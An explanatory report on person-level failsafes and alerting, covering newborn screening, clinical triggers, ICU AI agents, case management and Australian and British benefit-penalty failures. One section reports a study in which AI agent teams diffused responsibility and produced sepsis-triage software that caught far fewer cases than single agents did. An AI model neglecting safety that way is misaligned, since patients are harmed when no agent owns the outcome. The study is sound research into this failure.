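The flags cover only a missing card or an outstanding repeat. According to *NBSFS operational level agreements for laboratory users*, a baby whose tests are incomplete for any other reason doesn't appear on the maternity site's page. Those babies are on a separate list that only laboratory staff can see, and staff must check it at least weekly.

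### Baby Russell

Official guidance on learning from incidents, *Newborn blood spot screening*, describes a real case under the name Baby Russell. His condition worsened in a local hospital's neonatal unit, and on the morning of day 5 he was moved to a more specialised unit. Staff at the first unit were busy stabilising him and didn't take the blood sample. Staff at the second assumed the first had taken it, because he arrived on the day it was due.

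The second unit had a check that should have exposed the mistake. Every weekday, an administrator confirmed that all the babies on the unit were on its failsafe list. But the administrator was on leave, and nobody had taken over the job. Russell's record stayed with the first unit until it was flagged there on day 12. Staff then transferred the record and phoned the second unit.

| Step | Russell | If sampled on day 5 |
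|---|---|---|
| Blood sample | Day 13 | Day 5 |
| Sample reaches the laboratory | Day 15 | Day 7 |
| Positive result | Day 16 | Day 8 |
| Specialist team sees him | Day 17 | Day 9 |
| Treatment begins | Day 18 | Day 10 |

The last column assumes each step would have taken as long as it did in Russell's case. He had congenital hypothyroidism, in which the thyroid gland makes too little hormone, and delaying treatment can cause permanent brain damage. A national standard requires babies with this result to enter specialist care by day 14, so he entered three days late.

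The failsafe flagged Russell too late to meet that standard. The specialists saw him five days after the flag, so the flag would have had to appear by day 9. Flagging every baby without a card on day 9 would cause many false alarms, because staff may take the sample as late as day 8 and the card then has to reach the laboratory.

Recording an extra event could solve this. The failsafe receives information about a sample only from the laboratory, but a midwife could scan the card's barcode at the bedside. On day 9, a monitor could then flag any baby with no scan, without waiting for the post. It could also raise an alert whenever a baby aged five days or older changes hospital with no scan on record. For Russell, that alert would have come the same day.

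A repeat sample can also be taken too late. Another baby in the guidance had two samples with too little blood, on days 7 and 16. Nobody followed up the laboratory's second repeat request until day 53, and staff took the next sample on day 60. The cystic fibrosis test is unreliable after eight weeks (56 days), so the baby could no longer have it. On day 53, there were still three days left to take a usable sample. A separate alert at, say, day 45 would have warned staff that the deadline was close.

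### Babies the failsafe found

Public Health England's *NHS Newborn Blood Spot Screening Programme News* (2014) lists ten babies whom the failsafe found before the child health records department did:

- five whose samples were in a batch that never reached the laboratory
- two admitted to children's hospitals on day 4
- two whose mothers told the community midwife that the hospital had done the test, although no sample reached the laboratory
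- one foster child who had moved between two addresses

In most of these cases, each service could have done its own job correctly.

The failsafe's national effect is harder to measure. Coverage rose from 81.8% in 2010 to 97.8% in 2018–19, according to Public Health England's *Latest annual NHS newborn blood spot screening data report published* (2021). The failsafe reached nearly every maternity unit by the end of 2014, but data reporting and sample collection also improved, so we can't attribute the whole rise to the failsafe. In January to March 2025, coverage was 97.7%, according to *Antenatal and newborn screening KPI data*, which left 3,026 of 130,459 babies without a timely result on record. That total doesn't separate babies who were tested late from those who weren't tested at all.

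Red flags also became rarer. A weekly report lists any site with more than four red-flagged babies, not counting those who need repeats. No site exceeded four in the first three weeks of February 2017, compared with eight sites in the same weeks of 2016, according to Public Health England's *Newborn blood spot failsafe reports show more maternity units are screening babies* (2017). However, the weekly report would list no sites even if every site had four babies with no sample. A few babies, mostly those who needed repeats, still reached day 35 without completing screening.

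### How the alerts go wrong

Some faults in the failsafe flag babies who have already had the test. Others hide babies who haven't.

| Fault | What staff see | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Birth dates on card and record differ | A flag for a baby already tested | Wasted work or a rejected sample |
| Laboratory upload is late or fails | A flag for a baby already tested | Wasted work |
| Record is on the wrong site | A flag at a hospital not caring for the baby | Delay |
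| Staff wrongly mark a baby "out of England" | No flag | Missed baby |
| Baby moves in from abroad | No record | Missed baby |
| Birth notifications stop arriving | No new records | Missed babies |

In a case from the 2014 newsletter, a midwife entered the wrong date when notifying a birth, so the baby's day 5 sample appeared to come from a four-day-old, too young for the test. The laboratory rejected the sample and asked for another, which the mother refused. Correcting the date in the hospital's system would not have corrected it in the failsafe, which holds a separate copy. When a card and a record don't match, a laboratory technician has to compare them by hand and should do so within 48 hours.

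Records reach the wrong site because the failsafe usually reads only the first part of the postcode, such as HA4. If several sites share it, the record goes to the one linked to the hospital of birth. According to *How records are mapped to the NBSFS sites*, the record also goes there if the failsafe doesn't recognise the doctor's practice, for instance because the doctor works privately. In Public Health England's *Valuable feedback from newborn blood spot failsafe solution (NBSFS) survey* (2021), many of the 100 respondents complained about misplaced records. They also wanted to search nationally by date of birth or the mother's NHS number. Data protection rules allow a national search only by the baby's NHS number, which staff don't always know.

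Status codes are riskier because they can suppress an alert. A record marked "out of England" never triggers one, even if the baby has had no test. Staff need the code so that they don't chase families who have moved to Scotland, but selecting it by mistake can leave an untested baby unnoticed.

The failsafe partly guards against other wrong codes. If a laboratory result arrives for a baby marked as dead, the record reappears and staff must confirm the death, according to *NBSFS operational levels agreements for maternity users*. *An explanation of the notes in NBSFS* describes a similar warning when a sample arrives for a baby whose status was "declined" or "mother cannot be located". But these warnings depend on a sample, and none will arrive if a wrong code leads everyone to stop trying to test the baby. Requiring a second person to confirm any code that stops the flags would be a better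 safeguard.

Babies who move to England from abroad don't automatically get a record. Staff can request one, but according to the user guide this isn't normal practice. Coverage for these babies in early 2025 was 83.3%, and only 73.8% in London. One such baby arrived at two months old and left the country at nine months. Health professionals visited the family several times and recognised that the baby needed the test, but nobody completed it.

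The monitor can also fail without an obvious error. An empty tracking page could mean that every baby has had the test or that the monitor has stopped receiving records of new births. NHS England's *What to do if the newborn blood spot failsafe solution is unavailable* tells maternity staff to keep their own list of births if the failsafe is down, or if it is running but no new births appear. Afterwards, they check that every baby on the list has a record and eventually a result.

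Finally, an accurate flag helps only if somebody acts on it. In one case, a baby's 28-day sample got lost and the failsafe flagged the record, but staff assumed the sample was still in the post. The laboratory eventually contacted them, and they repeated the sample nine days later. Staff can easily make this mistake if they often see flags for samples that turn up the next day.

### What Bavaria's letters found

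A central office in the German state of Bavaria compares births with newborn screening records and contacts the parents of any baby who seems to have no record. *A 25-Year Retrospective on Bavaria's Newborn Screening Programme* (Nennstiel, Brockow and colleagues, 2025) describes the office's work from 1999 to 2023. Of the roughly 110,000 babies born in Bavaria each year, the office contacts the parents of more than 4,500, and 100 to 200 of these babies then have a catch-up test. About one newborn in 730 has a condition the programme screens for.

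If the babies who have catch-up tests are as likely as any others to have a condition, the expected number of affected children found each year is:

`100 / 730 = 0.14 to 200 / 730 = 0.27`

That is one affected child every four to seven years. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that point to real problems, depends on what counts as a problem.

| Real problem | Found each year | Alerts for each one found | PPV |
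|---|---|---|---|
| Baby needs a catch-up test | 100–200 | 23–45 | 2.2–4.4% |
| Baby has one of the conditions | 0.14–0.27 | 16,000–33,000 | 0.003–0.006% |

These figures also assume that there are exactly 4,500 alerts a year, that the test finds every affected baby, and that none of the catch-up tests would have happened anyway. The true number of affected children could be higher. Nennstiel and colleagues traced some missed tests to transfers between hospitals, and babies ill enough to need a transfer may be more likely to have a condition.

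The check can be right about most babies and still have a low PPV. Suppose 150 babies a year need a catch-up test and the check flags all of them. The other 4,350 alerts are false alarms, so 97% of alerts are false, even though the check wrongly flags only 4% of the roughly 109,850 babies who don't need a test. For half the alerts to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one in 730 of those babies. A monitor for a rare problem therefore needs an extremely low false-alarm rate to avoid a low PPV.

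Most of the false alarms probably came from late or unmatched records. Over the 25 years, about 1,650 babies a year never had a Bavarian screening record, mostly because a laboratory outside Bavaria had tested them. If the office contacted 4,500 families a year, most of the other babies' records must have turned up later.

Nennstiel and colleagues question whether the effort is still appropriate and suggest that digital records could work better. The letters could still be worthwhile. If each alert cost €5 in postage and staff time, finding one affected child would cost roughly €80,000 to €165,000, which might be reasonable to prevent a lifelong disability. The main drawback could instead be the worry for thousands of parents whose babies have already been tested.

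The same office achieves far more by chasing repeat tests. Over the 25 years, it had to intervene for 3,754 babies who had a positive first result but no follow-up on record. Of these, 122, or about one in 31, had a condition that would otherwise not have been diagnosed in time. The work is similar, but a positive first result makes a condition much more likely, so an office with limited staff should follow up these babies first. Since January 2025, laboratories and screening centres throughout Germany have had to check that repeat tests take place.

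### Trials of electronic triggers

An abnormal test result raises the chance of a real problem in the same way. Electronic triggers are rules that search medical records for such results and for signs that nobody followed them up. They also predate language models. Daniel Murphy, Hardeep Singh and colleagues tested them in a cluster-randomised trial, which randomises groups instead of individuals. Each group was one clinician's patients.

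*Communicating Findings of Delayed Diagnostic Evaluation to Primary Care Providers* (Meyer, Murphy and Singh, 2016) reports that the trial covered 72 clinicians and about 118,400 patients at a veterans' hospital system and a private one. The triggers flagged 1,256 patients, about 1%, for possible lung, bowel or prostate cancer, after excluding those who needed no further tests, such as patients who had already had them. Reviewers read the records and confirmed that 749 of the flagged patients needed follow-up, a positive predictive value of 60%.

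The researchers alerted clinicians in one group to their confirmed cases and left the other group to usual care. Half the bowel patients had a diagnostic evaluation within 104 days with the alerts, compared with 200 days without them. For prostate patients, the time until 40% had an evaluation fell from 192 days to 144. The 19 lung patients were too few to show a clear difference. Cancer was found in 13 patients in the alert group and 10 in the other, but the trial was far too small to show whether the alerts improved health.

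Secure emails led to follow-up for only 41 of 369 patients, and phone calls then led to follow-up for 225 of the remaining 328. By the end, 73.4% of patients in the alert group had an evaluation, compared with 52.2% under usual care. On those figures, the researchers had to report about five confirmed delays, and read about eight flagged records, for each additional patient evaluated.

Later trials had weaker results. *A Multilevel Primary Care Intervention to Improve Follow-Up* (Atlas, Tosteson and colleagues, 2023) covered 11,980 patients flagged as overdue for follow-up after cancer screening at 44 American practices. Some practices had only reminders in the patient's record, while others also sent a letter and then phoned. The flags were again imperfect. A later review found that 3,800 of the patients (32%) had not been eligible, many because they had already had their follow-up or had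 left the practice.

*Future Health Today and patients at risk of undiagnosed cancer* (Chima, Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of software that searched for abnormal blood results at 40 Australian practices. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 30% of patients would have proper follow-up without the software, but 70% did, which left much less room for improvement.

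| Trial | Intervention | Followed up with it | Comparison group | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | Emails, then calls to clinicians | 73.4% | 52.2% | 7 months |
| Atlas and colleagues | Reminders in the record | 22.7% | 22.9% | 120 days |
| Atlas and colleagues | Reminders, then a letter and call to the patient | 31.0% | 22.9% | 120 days |
| Chima and colleagues | Software prompts and patient lists | 76.0% | 70.0% | 12 months |

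After adjustment, the difference in the Australian trial was only 2.6 percentage points and could have been due to chance. The trials suggest that detecting a delay does little unless somebody contacts a person about it. Deciding who should make that contact is a question of case management. *Interventions to Improve Adherence to Clinical Guidelines* (2025), a review of lung nodule follow-up, similarly suggests that tracking systems help more when they automatically alert clinicians to overdue scans, although the studies defined completed follow-up differently.

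A trigger with a lower positive predictive value (PPV) may be the better choice if it finds more missed opportunities for diagnosis. HealthDay's *Rules-Based Electronic Triggers Effectively ID Missed Opportunities in Diagnosis* reports on six triggers applied to emergency visits in the US veterans' health system. The trigger for abnormal test results without follow-up flagged 2,090 records, and 52.4% of a reviewed sample contained a missed opportunity. The trigger for unexpected return visits flagged 116,785 records, with a PPV of 11.0%. If the samples were representative, the return-visit trigger would find about 12,800 missed opportunities and the test-result trigger about 1,100. However, reviewers would have to read over 100,000 more records to find the additional ones.

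### Early warning scores

A test is either overdue or not, but a patient in hospital can deteriorate gradually. Early warning scores combine several measurements into one number that nurses recalculate throughout the stay. Under Britain's National Early Warning Score, for example, a patient breathing 22 times a minute gets 2 points, a pulse of 112 adds 2, and a temperature of 38.4°C adds 1. None of these is alarming alone, and separate checks might miss the combination, but a total of 5 triggers an urgent review.

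A score calculated afresh each time ignores what happened before. A patient who stays at 5 points all night can trigger an alert at every measurement, although nothing has changed. Another patient with 5 points may have had 0 that morning, which is much more worrying. A monitor that stores each patient's history can respond to the two patients differently.

*A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem of repeated alerts using intensive care records. Simple threshold rules detected 84.6% of episodes in which patients met standard criteria for organ failure, sepsis or kidney injury, but issued 45.3 alerts for each episode detected. Blocking repeats for 12 hours after an alert cut this to 5.9, but detection fell to 69.7%, apparently because some of the blocked alerts would have caught real episodes.

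### An AI agent in intensive care

Yang and colleagues built ICUGuardian, a group of AI agents designed to avoid this trade-off. Each hour, one agent updates a record of the patient's condition and treatment, and another decides whether to propose an alert. A conventional program then blocks the alert if it repeats an earlier one about the same problem, unless the problem has worsened or returned. Doctors can also ask the system questions about the patient.

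The researchers replayed 100 past intensive-care stays from three databases, covering 317.5 patient-days. At each of 7,742 hourly steps, the agents could read only what was on record by that time. The table shows the results for the 175 episodes of organ failure, sepsis or kidney injury.

| Method | Episodes detected | Alerts per detected episode |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rules | 84.6% | 45.3 |
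| Threshold rules with a 12-hour block | 69.7% | 5.9 |
| Single AI agent using the same language model | 13.1% | About 10 |
| ICUGuardian | 71.4% | 2.6 |

The single agent had the same medical calculators and could keep notes, but it had no organised patient history. Its poor result suggests that a capable model isn't enough for this task. ICUGuardian detected about as many episodes as the rules with a 12-hour block, but raised fewer than half as many alerts per episode.

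ICUGuardian also anticipated 78.7% of 61 new treatments, such as a ventilator or drugs to raise blood pressure, with 271 alerts. The single agent anticipated 41.0% with 876 alerts, and no conventional method reached 50%. For most of the 13 treatments it missed, ICUGuardian had recorded the abnormality but classified the criteria for that treatment as unmet. It missed one because of the block on repeated alerts.

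False alarms remained common, with 195 of the 271 alerts (72%) matching no eligible treatment. That may overstate the problem, since doctors sometimes give a treatment late or choose another one. For 128 alerts, the patient never had the treatment during the recorded stay, but 83 of those alerts coincided with a relevant abnormality. The other 45, or 17% of all alerts, had neither the treatment nor a relevant abnormality. At the same alert rate, a 20-bed unit would receive about 17 treatment alerts a day, of which about 12 would match no eligible treatment.

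Three intensive-care doctors rated the timing of 46 alerts without knowing which times came from ICUGuardian and which were the actual treatment times. They considered the alert times appropriate in 82.6% of ratings, and the alerts came a median of 4.8 hours before treatment. They gave low ratings to alerts more than 12 hours ahead. All 46 alerts concerned patients who did have the treatment, so the ratings can't show how doctors would view the 128 alerts that were not followed by the treatment.

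Yang and colleagues also chose stays with more events than usual, which makes the alerts look more precise than they would be on an ordinary ward. At most 76 of the 271 alerts (28%) matched a treatment. If treatments were half as common and the number of unmatched alerts stayed the same, the share would fall to 16%. A replay can't show whether doctors would have acted sooner or patients would have done better.

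### After the patient goes home

An intensive-care patient is measured every hour, but a patient at home may go weeks without a measurement. In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe Healink, a group of AI agents they built to answer patients' questions after treatment. It stores a profile of each patient, including prescriptions from different departments, so that one department's advice doesn't conflict with a drug prescribed by another.

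The researchers tested Healink on 400 real questions from patients in China. On 85 cases, 16 doctors compared its answers with human doctors' replies without knowing who had written them, and rated Healink's more highly. The human doctors had written their replies while handling 40 to 60 questions a shift, so the comparison was with rushed everyday care.

Healink's stored profile brings it closer to person-level safety than a chatbot that uses only the latest message. But each test case began with a patient who wrote in, so the results measure the quality of answers and not whether the system would detect a patient who had stopped taking her medicine and contacted nobody. A monitor would need a deadline, such as seven days for her to reply or collect a prescription, and somebody to phone her if she missed it.

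### Choosing a threshold

Every monitor that scores risk needs a threshold for alerts, and a lower threshold catches more problems but raises more false alarms. The usual method is to try several thresholds on past records and count the problems caught and the false alarms at each. This table uses invented figures for a ward where 20 patients deteriorated.

| Alert at | Patients caught | Alerts | PPV | Extra false alarms per extra patient caught |
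|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 8 | 20 | 40% | – |
| 5 points | 14 | 60 | 23% | 6 |
| 3 points | 18 | 200 | 9% | 34 |

If the hospital is willing to make up to 20 needless checks to catch one more patient, it should set the threshold at 5 points. Lowering it to 3 would catch four more patients, but would require 34 more needless checks for each of them. This is easy to miss because the average across all patients caught at 3 points is only about 10 needless checks each. If the hospital were willing to make 50 needless checks to catch one more patient, 3 points would be the better choice.

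The same reasoning gives a rule for a monitor that estimates the probability of a problem. If catching a real problem is worth B and a needless check costs C, an alert is worthwhile when:

`probability > C / (B + C)`

If B is 20 times C, the monitor should raise an alert when a patient's estimated probability of having the problem is above about 5%. This works only if the estimates are accurate, meaning that about 5 in 100 patients with an estimate of 5% have the problem.

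Staff time may force a higher threshold. If nurses can check 10 patients a day and the monitor sends 40 alerts, they will skip most of them, and not necessarily the least urgent. The hospital has to hire more staff, raise the threshold or rank the alerts. It also needs to test the threshold on patients whose records weren't used to choose it, and again whenever the monitor moves to a new group. A threshold that works in intensive care could produce far more false alarms on a ward where few patients deteriorate.

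## Managing the case and tracing the cause

When a monitor raises an alert, someone has to help the affected person and then find out what went wrong. Organisations usually track this work in a case management system, where each case records one person's problem from start to finish. A case includes the person's identity, open tasks, milestones reached, deadlines and the case owner, meaning the person or team that must act.

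### Stages, conditions and milestones

Case Management Model and Notation (CMMN) is a standard for describing such cases so that software can run them. The Object Management Group, an industry standards body, first published it in 2014. A designer using CMMN lists the possible pieces of work and the conditions under which each can start or end. A flowchart would fix the order of steps in advance, but the order of casework often depends on what turns up.

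Suppose Priya, an invented claimant, misses an appointment that her benefit depends on, then uploads a medical certificate.

| CMMN element | What it is | In Priya's case |
|---|---|---|
| Case file | Documents and data | The missed appointment and the certificate |
| Task | Work for a person or a program | Read the certificate |
| Stage | A group of related tasks | Decide whether she had a good reason |
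| Milestone | A result, with no work of its own | "Reason decided" |
| Sentry | A condition for starting or ending work | Payment can stop only after "reason decided" |
| Timer | An event at a set time | Five working days after the upload |

A sentry can wait for an event, test the case file, or do both. The sentry for stopping Priya's payment might be:

`ON "reason decided" IF outcome = "no good reason" AND unread_documents = 0`

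The last part is a person-level property attached to an adverse step. As a formula, the property is:

`ALWAYS ∀p: stop_payment(p) IMPLIES NOT unread_certificate(p)`

A monitor would report a violation after the payment had stopped, while the sentry prevents it.

It's easy to attach the condition wrongly. CMMN lets a task start as soon as any one of its entry conditions holds, so adding "no unread documents" as a separate condition creates another way to trigger the payment stop instead of restricting the existing ones. The requirement has to be part of every existing condition.

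The sentry also reads only its own case file. If Priya gave her certificate to a job-search company, the benefits agency's file may show nothing unread, so the test has to query her joined history. An older program might also stop payments without going through the case system. The safest place for the test is therefore the payment system, which every stop order has to reach.

### Australia: cancelled without a decision

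Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. Employment service providers record most of these failures, the agency Services Australia decides on financial penalties, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the whole scheme.

Repeated failures give a person demerits. After five, Services Australia assesses whether she can meet her requirements, and if she can, she enters the "Penalty Zone". There, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and the second costs two. The third cancels the payment, so she gets nothing for four weeks and has to reapply.

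Until April 2022, the law required cancellation at that point. An amendment then changed "must" to "may", so an officer who found no reasonable excuse also had to decide whether cancellation was appropriate in the person's circumstances. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), nobody made that second decision. As soon as an officer recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, the computer cancelled the payment.

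The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counted 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but only 16% of the people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness.

The missing step translates into a short rule:

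`ALWAYS ∀p: cancelled(p) IMPLIES ONCE[0, 7 days] decided_to_cancel(p)`

`decided_to_cancel` means an officer's recorded decision about the cancellation itself, and the seven-day limit is invented. The rule would have blocked the first automatic cancellation under the new law if run as a sentry, or raised an alert the next morning if run as a nightly check, whereas the agencies took much longer.

| Date | Event | Months after the change |
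|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2022 | The new law takes effect | 0 |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers raise the problem while advising on something else | 17 |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice | 23 |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR pauses these cancellations | 27 |
| November 2024 | DEWR briefs the Ombudsman's office | 31 |

If the cancellations came at an even rate, about 350 of the 985 happened after DEWR first learned of the problem.

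Probably no one would have written this rule in 2022. DEWR believed the amendment only brought the law into line with existing practice, so it changed neither its procedures nor its software. Its policy team thought the legal team understood the automation, while the legal team thought the policy team understood the amendment. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and described a meeting as "critically important", but accepted that nothing would change. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that Services Australia's quality checks were unlikely to find the error because the agency assumed the automation was lawful. A monitor based on the same assumption would not have raised an alert.

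A more general rule might have worked, such as requiring a recorded human decision before any step that takes away someone's income. It wouldn't have depended on noticing one changed word. But it would also have flagged lawful cancellations before 2022, and an officer could have satisfied it by clicking "yes" without thinking.

Another fault could have been detected without legal insight. Because of a software error, 88 people entered the Penalty Zone before Services Australia had completed their capability assessment. In CMMN terms, the stage had no working entry condition. The error dated from July 2018, and DEWR found it in May 2024. A rule requiring a completed assessment before entry would have raised an alert for the first of the 88.

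### Suspended before anyone has heard the reason

The unread medical certificate also has a close parallel in Australia. When a provider reported that someone in the Penalty Zone had failed to meet a requirement, the system suspended that person's payment immediately, while people outside the zone had five working days to explain first. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 reported failures in the zone and rejected 27% of them, about 4,900, after talking to the person. In 21% of the rejections, a medical condition had prevented the person from complying, and in another 21% the person had been confused about the requirement.

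If each report led to a suspension, a rule against suspending people before hearing their reasons could have prevented about 4,900 unjustified suspensions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended a similar rule, ideally with five days for everyone.

Officers often lacked the information they needed. From July to September 2024, Services Australia found that 51% of the 3,820 people it assessed were not capable of meeting their requirements. In 60% of those cases, the main reason was newly disclosed information. The provider records the Ombudsman examined were often minimal and generic, so some of these people may already have told their provider things that the provider did not record. A shared case file would help only if providers wrote down what people told them.

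According to DEWR, two penalties resumed on 26 October 2026: suspensions for refusing work, and cancellations for not reconnecting with employment services within four weeks. The Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) reports that the same rules led to more than 80,000 cancellations in one year before the pause. At that volume, even a rare error would affect many people. DEWR had earlier found that the software started the four-week count too soon, giving people two fewer days to reconnect. A monitor could check that each person gets the full 28 days.

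Even a correct count of days can start from the wrong date. *An Australian's Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish* (O'Donovan, 2026) describes a man whose claim for unemployment benefit was granted on 21 July 2025. Two days later, his payment was cancelled because he hadn't agreed to a job plan within 28 days of an interview. Most of those 28 days must have passed while he was waiting for a decision on his claim. Counting only the days after a claim is granted would have prevented the cancellation.

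### Britain: alerts that nobody opened

Unlike in Australia, where payments stopped too soon, payments in Britain continued for too long. Carer's Allowance is £83.30 a week for people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for a disabled person. In 2025–26, a carer could earn up to £196 a week after tax and certain expenses, but if she earned a penny more, she lost all of that week's allowance.

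The tax authority, HMRC, sends the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) an alert when a carer's earnings look too high. *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) found that DWP examined only about half of these alerts between 2019 and 2024. Even so, DWP detected earnings-related overpayments for one in five carers who combined Carer's Allowance with paid work. In a parliamentary debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, the minister Stephen Timms apologised and said that overpayments had continued for months even though DWP had been told about them.

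The missing step was to open the alert and tell the carer. A rule with a 14-day deadline would be:

`ALWAYS ∀p, a: earnings_alert(p, a) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0, 14 days] told(p, a)`

Suppose a carer named Grace gets a pay rise to £197 a week, and HMRC's alert reaches DWP four weeks later. If nobody tells her, the rule raises an alarm on the 15th day after the alert arrives. By then she has received six weeks of allowance in error, or £499.80. After a year, she would owe £4,331.60 for earning £52 over the limit.

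The alarm wouldn't have given DWP more staff. DWP used an algorithm to choose which alerts to investigate, and Sayce found that its purpose was to uncover as much overpayment as possible rather than to keep carers' payments accurate. But a daily count of overdue alerts would have made the problem harder for managers to ignore. DWP could also have met the deadline without extra investigators by automatically sending each carer HMRC's figure and asking her to check it.

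More seriously, carers couldn't tell when they were over the limit. A carer who earns £150 one week and £230 the next averages £190, which is under the limit. The regulations allowed some averaging, but DWP's 2020 guidance restricted it so much that staff said it virtually never happened. One carer told the review, "It's like playing a game where only the other side knows the rules." A monitor that followed the guidance would have wrongly flagged some carers. DWP is reassessing overpayments made between 10 April 2015 and 2 September 2025, according to the UK government's *Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* page.

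Carer's Allowance debt from all causes rose from £150 million in 2018–19 to £250 million in 2023–24, and the number of people in debt rose from about 80,000 to 137,000. Over roughly the same period, the average new overpayment fell from £1,471 to £988, which suggests DWP was finding overpayments earlier.

### A debt in one system and arrears in another

Some of these debts were larger than what the carer owed overall. About 70% of people who receive Carer's Allowance also receive Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, or another means-tested benefit. Universal Credit falls by a pound for every pound of Carer's Allowance. If Grace receives both and has to repay £4,331.60 of Carer's Allowance, she has probably received too little Universal Credit for the same weeks.

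But the two computer systems don't exchange this information, so Grace has to contact Universal Credit herself. If she doesn't know to do this, she may repay the whole debt and never get the arrears. Each system can apply its own rules correctly and still leave her thousands of pounds worse off. A person-level rule would prevent DWP from collecting the debt until someone had worked out what Universal Credit owed her.

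DWP also often adds a £50 penalty for failing to report a change. In 2024–25, Carer's Allowance claimants received 46% of the civil penalties it issued. A second rule could block the penalty if DWP already had an unopened alert about the same earnings.

### Who owns the alert

If Grace's debt triggers an alert, the Carer's Allowance and Universal Credit teams can each reply that their own figures are correct. An alert that no single service caused will often have no obvious owner, so the organisation should assign one based on who the affected person is, before anyone knows the cause. For example, each claimant could have a named caseworker and a deputy to cover leave.

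CMMN lets a designer specify the role that performs a task, such as "caseworker", but the organisation still has to make sure somebody holds that role every day. The ignored newborn alert shows that even staff at a named site may assume a problem is resolving itself. The owner should therefore have to accept the alert, and the case should stay open until the person's condition has changed, even if an email says it was "passed to another team".

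People who complain can also get stuck between services. When someone complained to Services Australia about a provider, the agency sent her a standard letter thanking her for her feedback and suggesting that she contact the relevant organisation. A case owner would contact the organisation for her.

If the owner doesn't respond, the case has to move to someone with more authority. The following times are invented and would be too slow for a medical emergency.

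| Situation | Who acts | What pauses |
|---|---|---|
| New alert | Caseworker | Any new penalty or debt collection for this person |
| No response after one working day | Deputy | The same steps |
| No response after three working days | Manager with authority over every service involved | Any other automated step that could worsen the harm |
| Same fault affects several people | Senior official | The faulty step, for everyone |

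Deciding what to pause requires care, because a pause can also do harm. If DWP keeps paying Grace while it investigates, she has money for food, but her debt grows by £83.30 a week. A fairer pause would continue the payments and cancel any debt that builds up because of the department's delay. This would cost public money, but it would give the department a reason to act quickly.

A pause also has to cover everything that depends on the paused step. In February 2025, seven months after DEWR paused the cancellations, Services Australia was still writing to people to warn that their next failure might lead to a cancellation. Other penalties that DEWR later judged doubtful also continued, some until March 2025. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR's secretary, Duggan, expects the remaining penalties to resume in early 2027, once safeguards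 for human decision-making are in place.

### Diffusion of responsibility in AI teams

Psychologists use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also act. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in teams of AI agents.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model. The instructions said to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught.

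With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's average score was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 35 to 36 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap did not grow with capability. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

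The researchers then changed how the teams worked. One change made a coding agent the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to edit any part of it. Another had the manager write a safety document for everyone before dividing up the work. This table shows the estimated gains over an ordinary team on the sepsis task, across all five models.

| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught | Gain left after accounting for testing, finding and fixing |
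|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Group chat | 13 points (could be chance) | 3 points |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Safety lead and document | 32 points | 12 points |

The last column accounts for whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. These three behaviours explain most of the safety lead's benefit but almost none of the document's. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the work.

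Telling all eight coding agents that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work. For casework, this suggests giving one owner both the responsibility and the power to change what other services do. The evidence is indirect because the agents were writing software, not managing cases. The safety lead alone also gave uneven results on two of the models, and all five models were versions of Claude. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

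Neither benefit failure involved an AI agent, and little evidence has yet been published on agents that manage whole cases. The uses reported in 2026 are mostly narrower, such as reading documents for Medicaid applications or filing requests with insurers. The Australian government has committed to involving humans in key parts of penalty decisions. In 2022, Parliament also required DEWR to set out protections for people who use its digital services. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, DEWR drafted and consulted on these protections in 2022 and 2023, but then deferred them. DEWR held a public consultation on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses after the penalties resumed.

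### An alert doesn't say what to fix

A person-level alert is a poor bug report. When a program fails its own test, engineers know which program to examine, but if the alert is "Ana has lost more than £200", the fault could lie with any of the services that took her money, or with none of them. This is one reason to keep agent-level checks.

The caseworker can often help Ana before anyone knows the cause, for instance by refunding a deduction. The cause is easier to find when several people have similar alerts. The 985 Australian cancellations all lacked the same decision, and in the Medicaid error, whole families lost coverage on the same day over one form. An analyst can group alerts by the last step before the harm, or by the missing step, and start with the largest group.

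For a single case, the analyst can use a counterfactual test to check whether the harm would still have happened if one service had acted differently. Suppose that in one month the benefits agency takes £150 from Ana, the court takes £90 and her landlord takes £60. Her total loss is £300, which is £100 over the limit.

- Without the agency's deduction, she would lose £150, which is within the limit.
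- Without the court's, she would lose £210, which is over it.
- Without the landlord's, she would lose £240, which is also over it.

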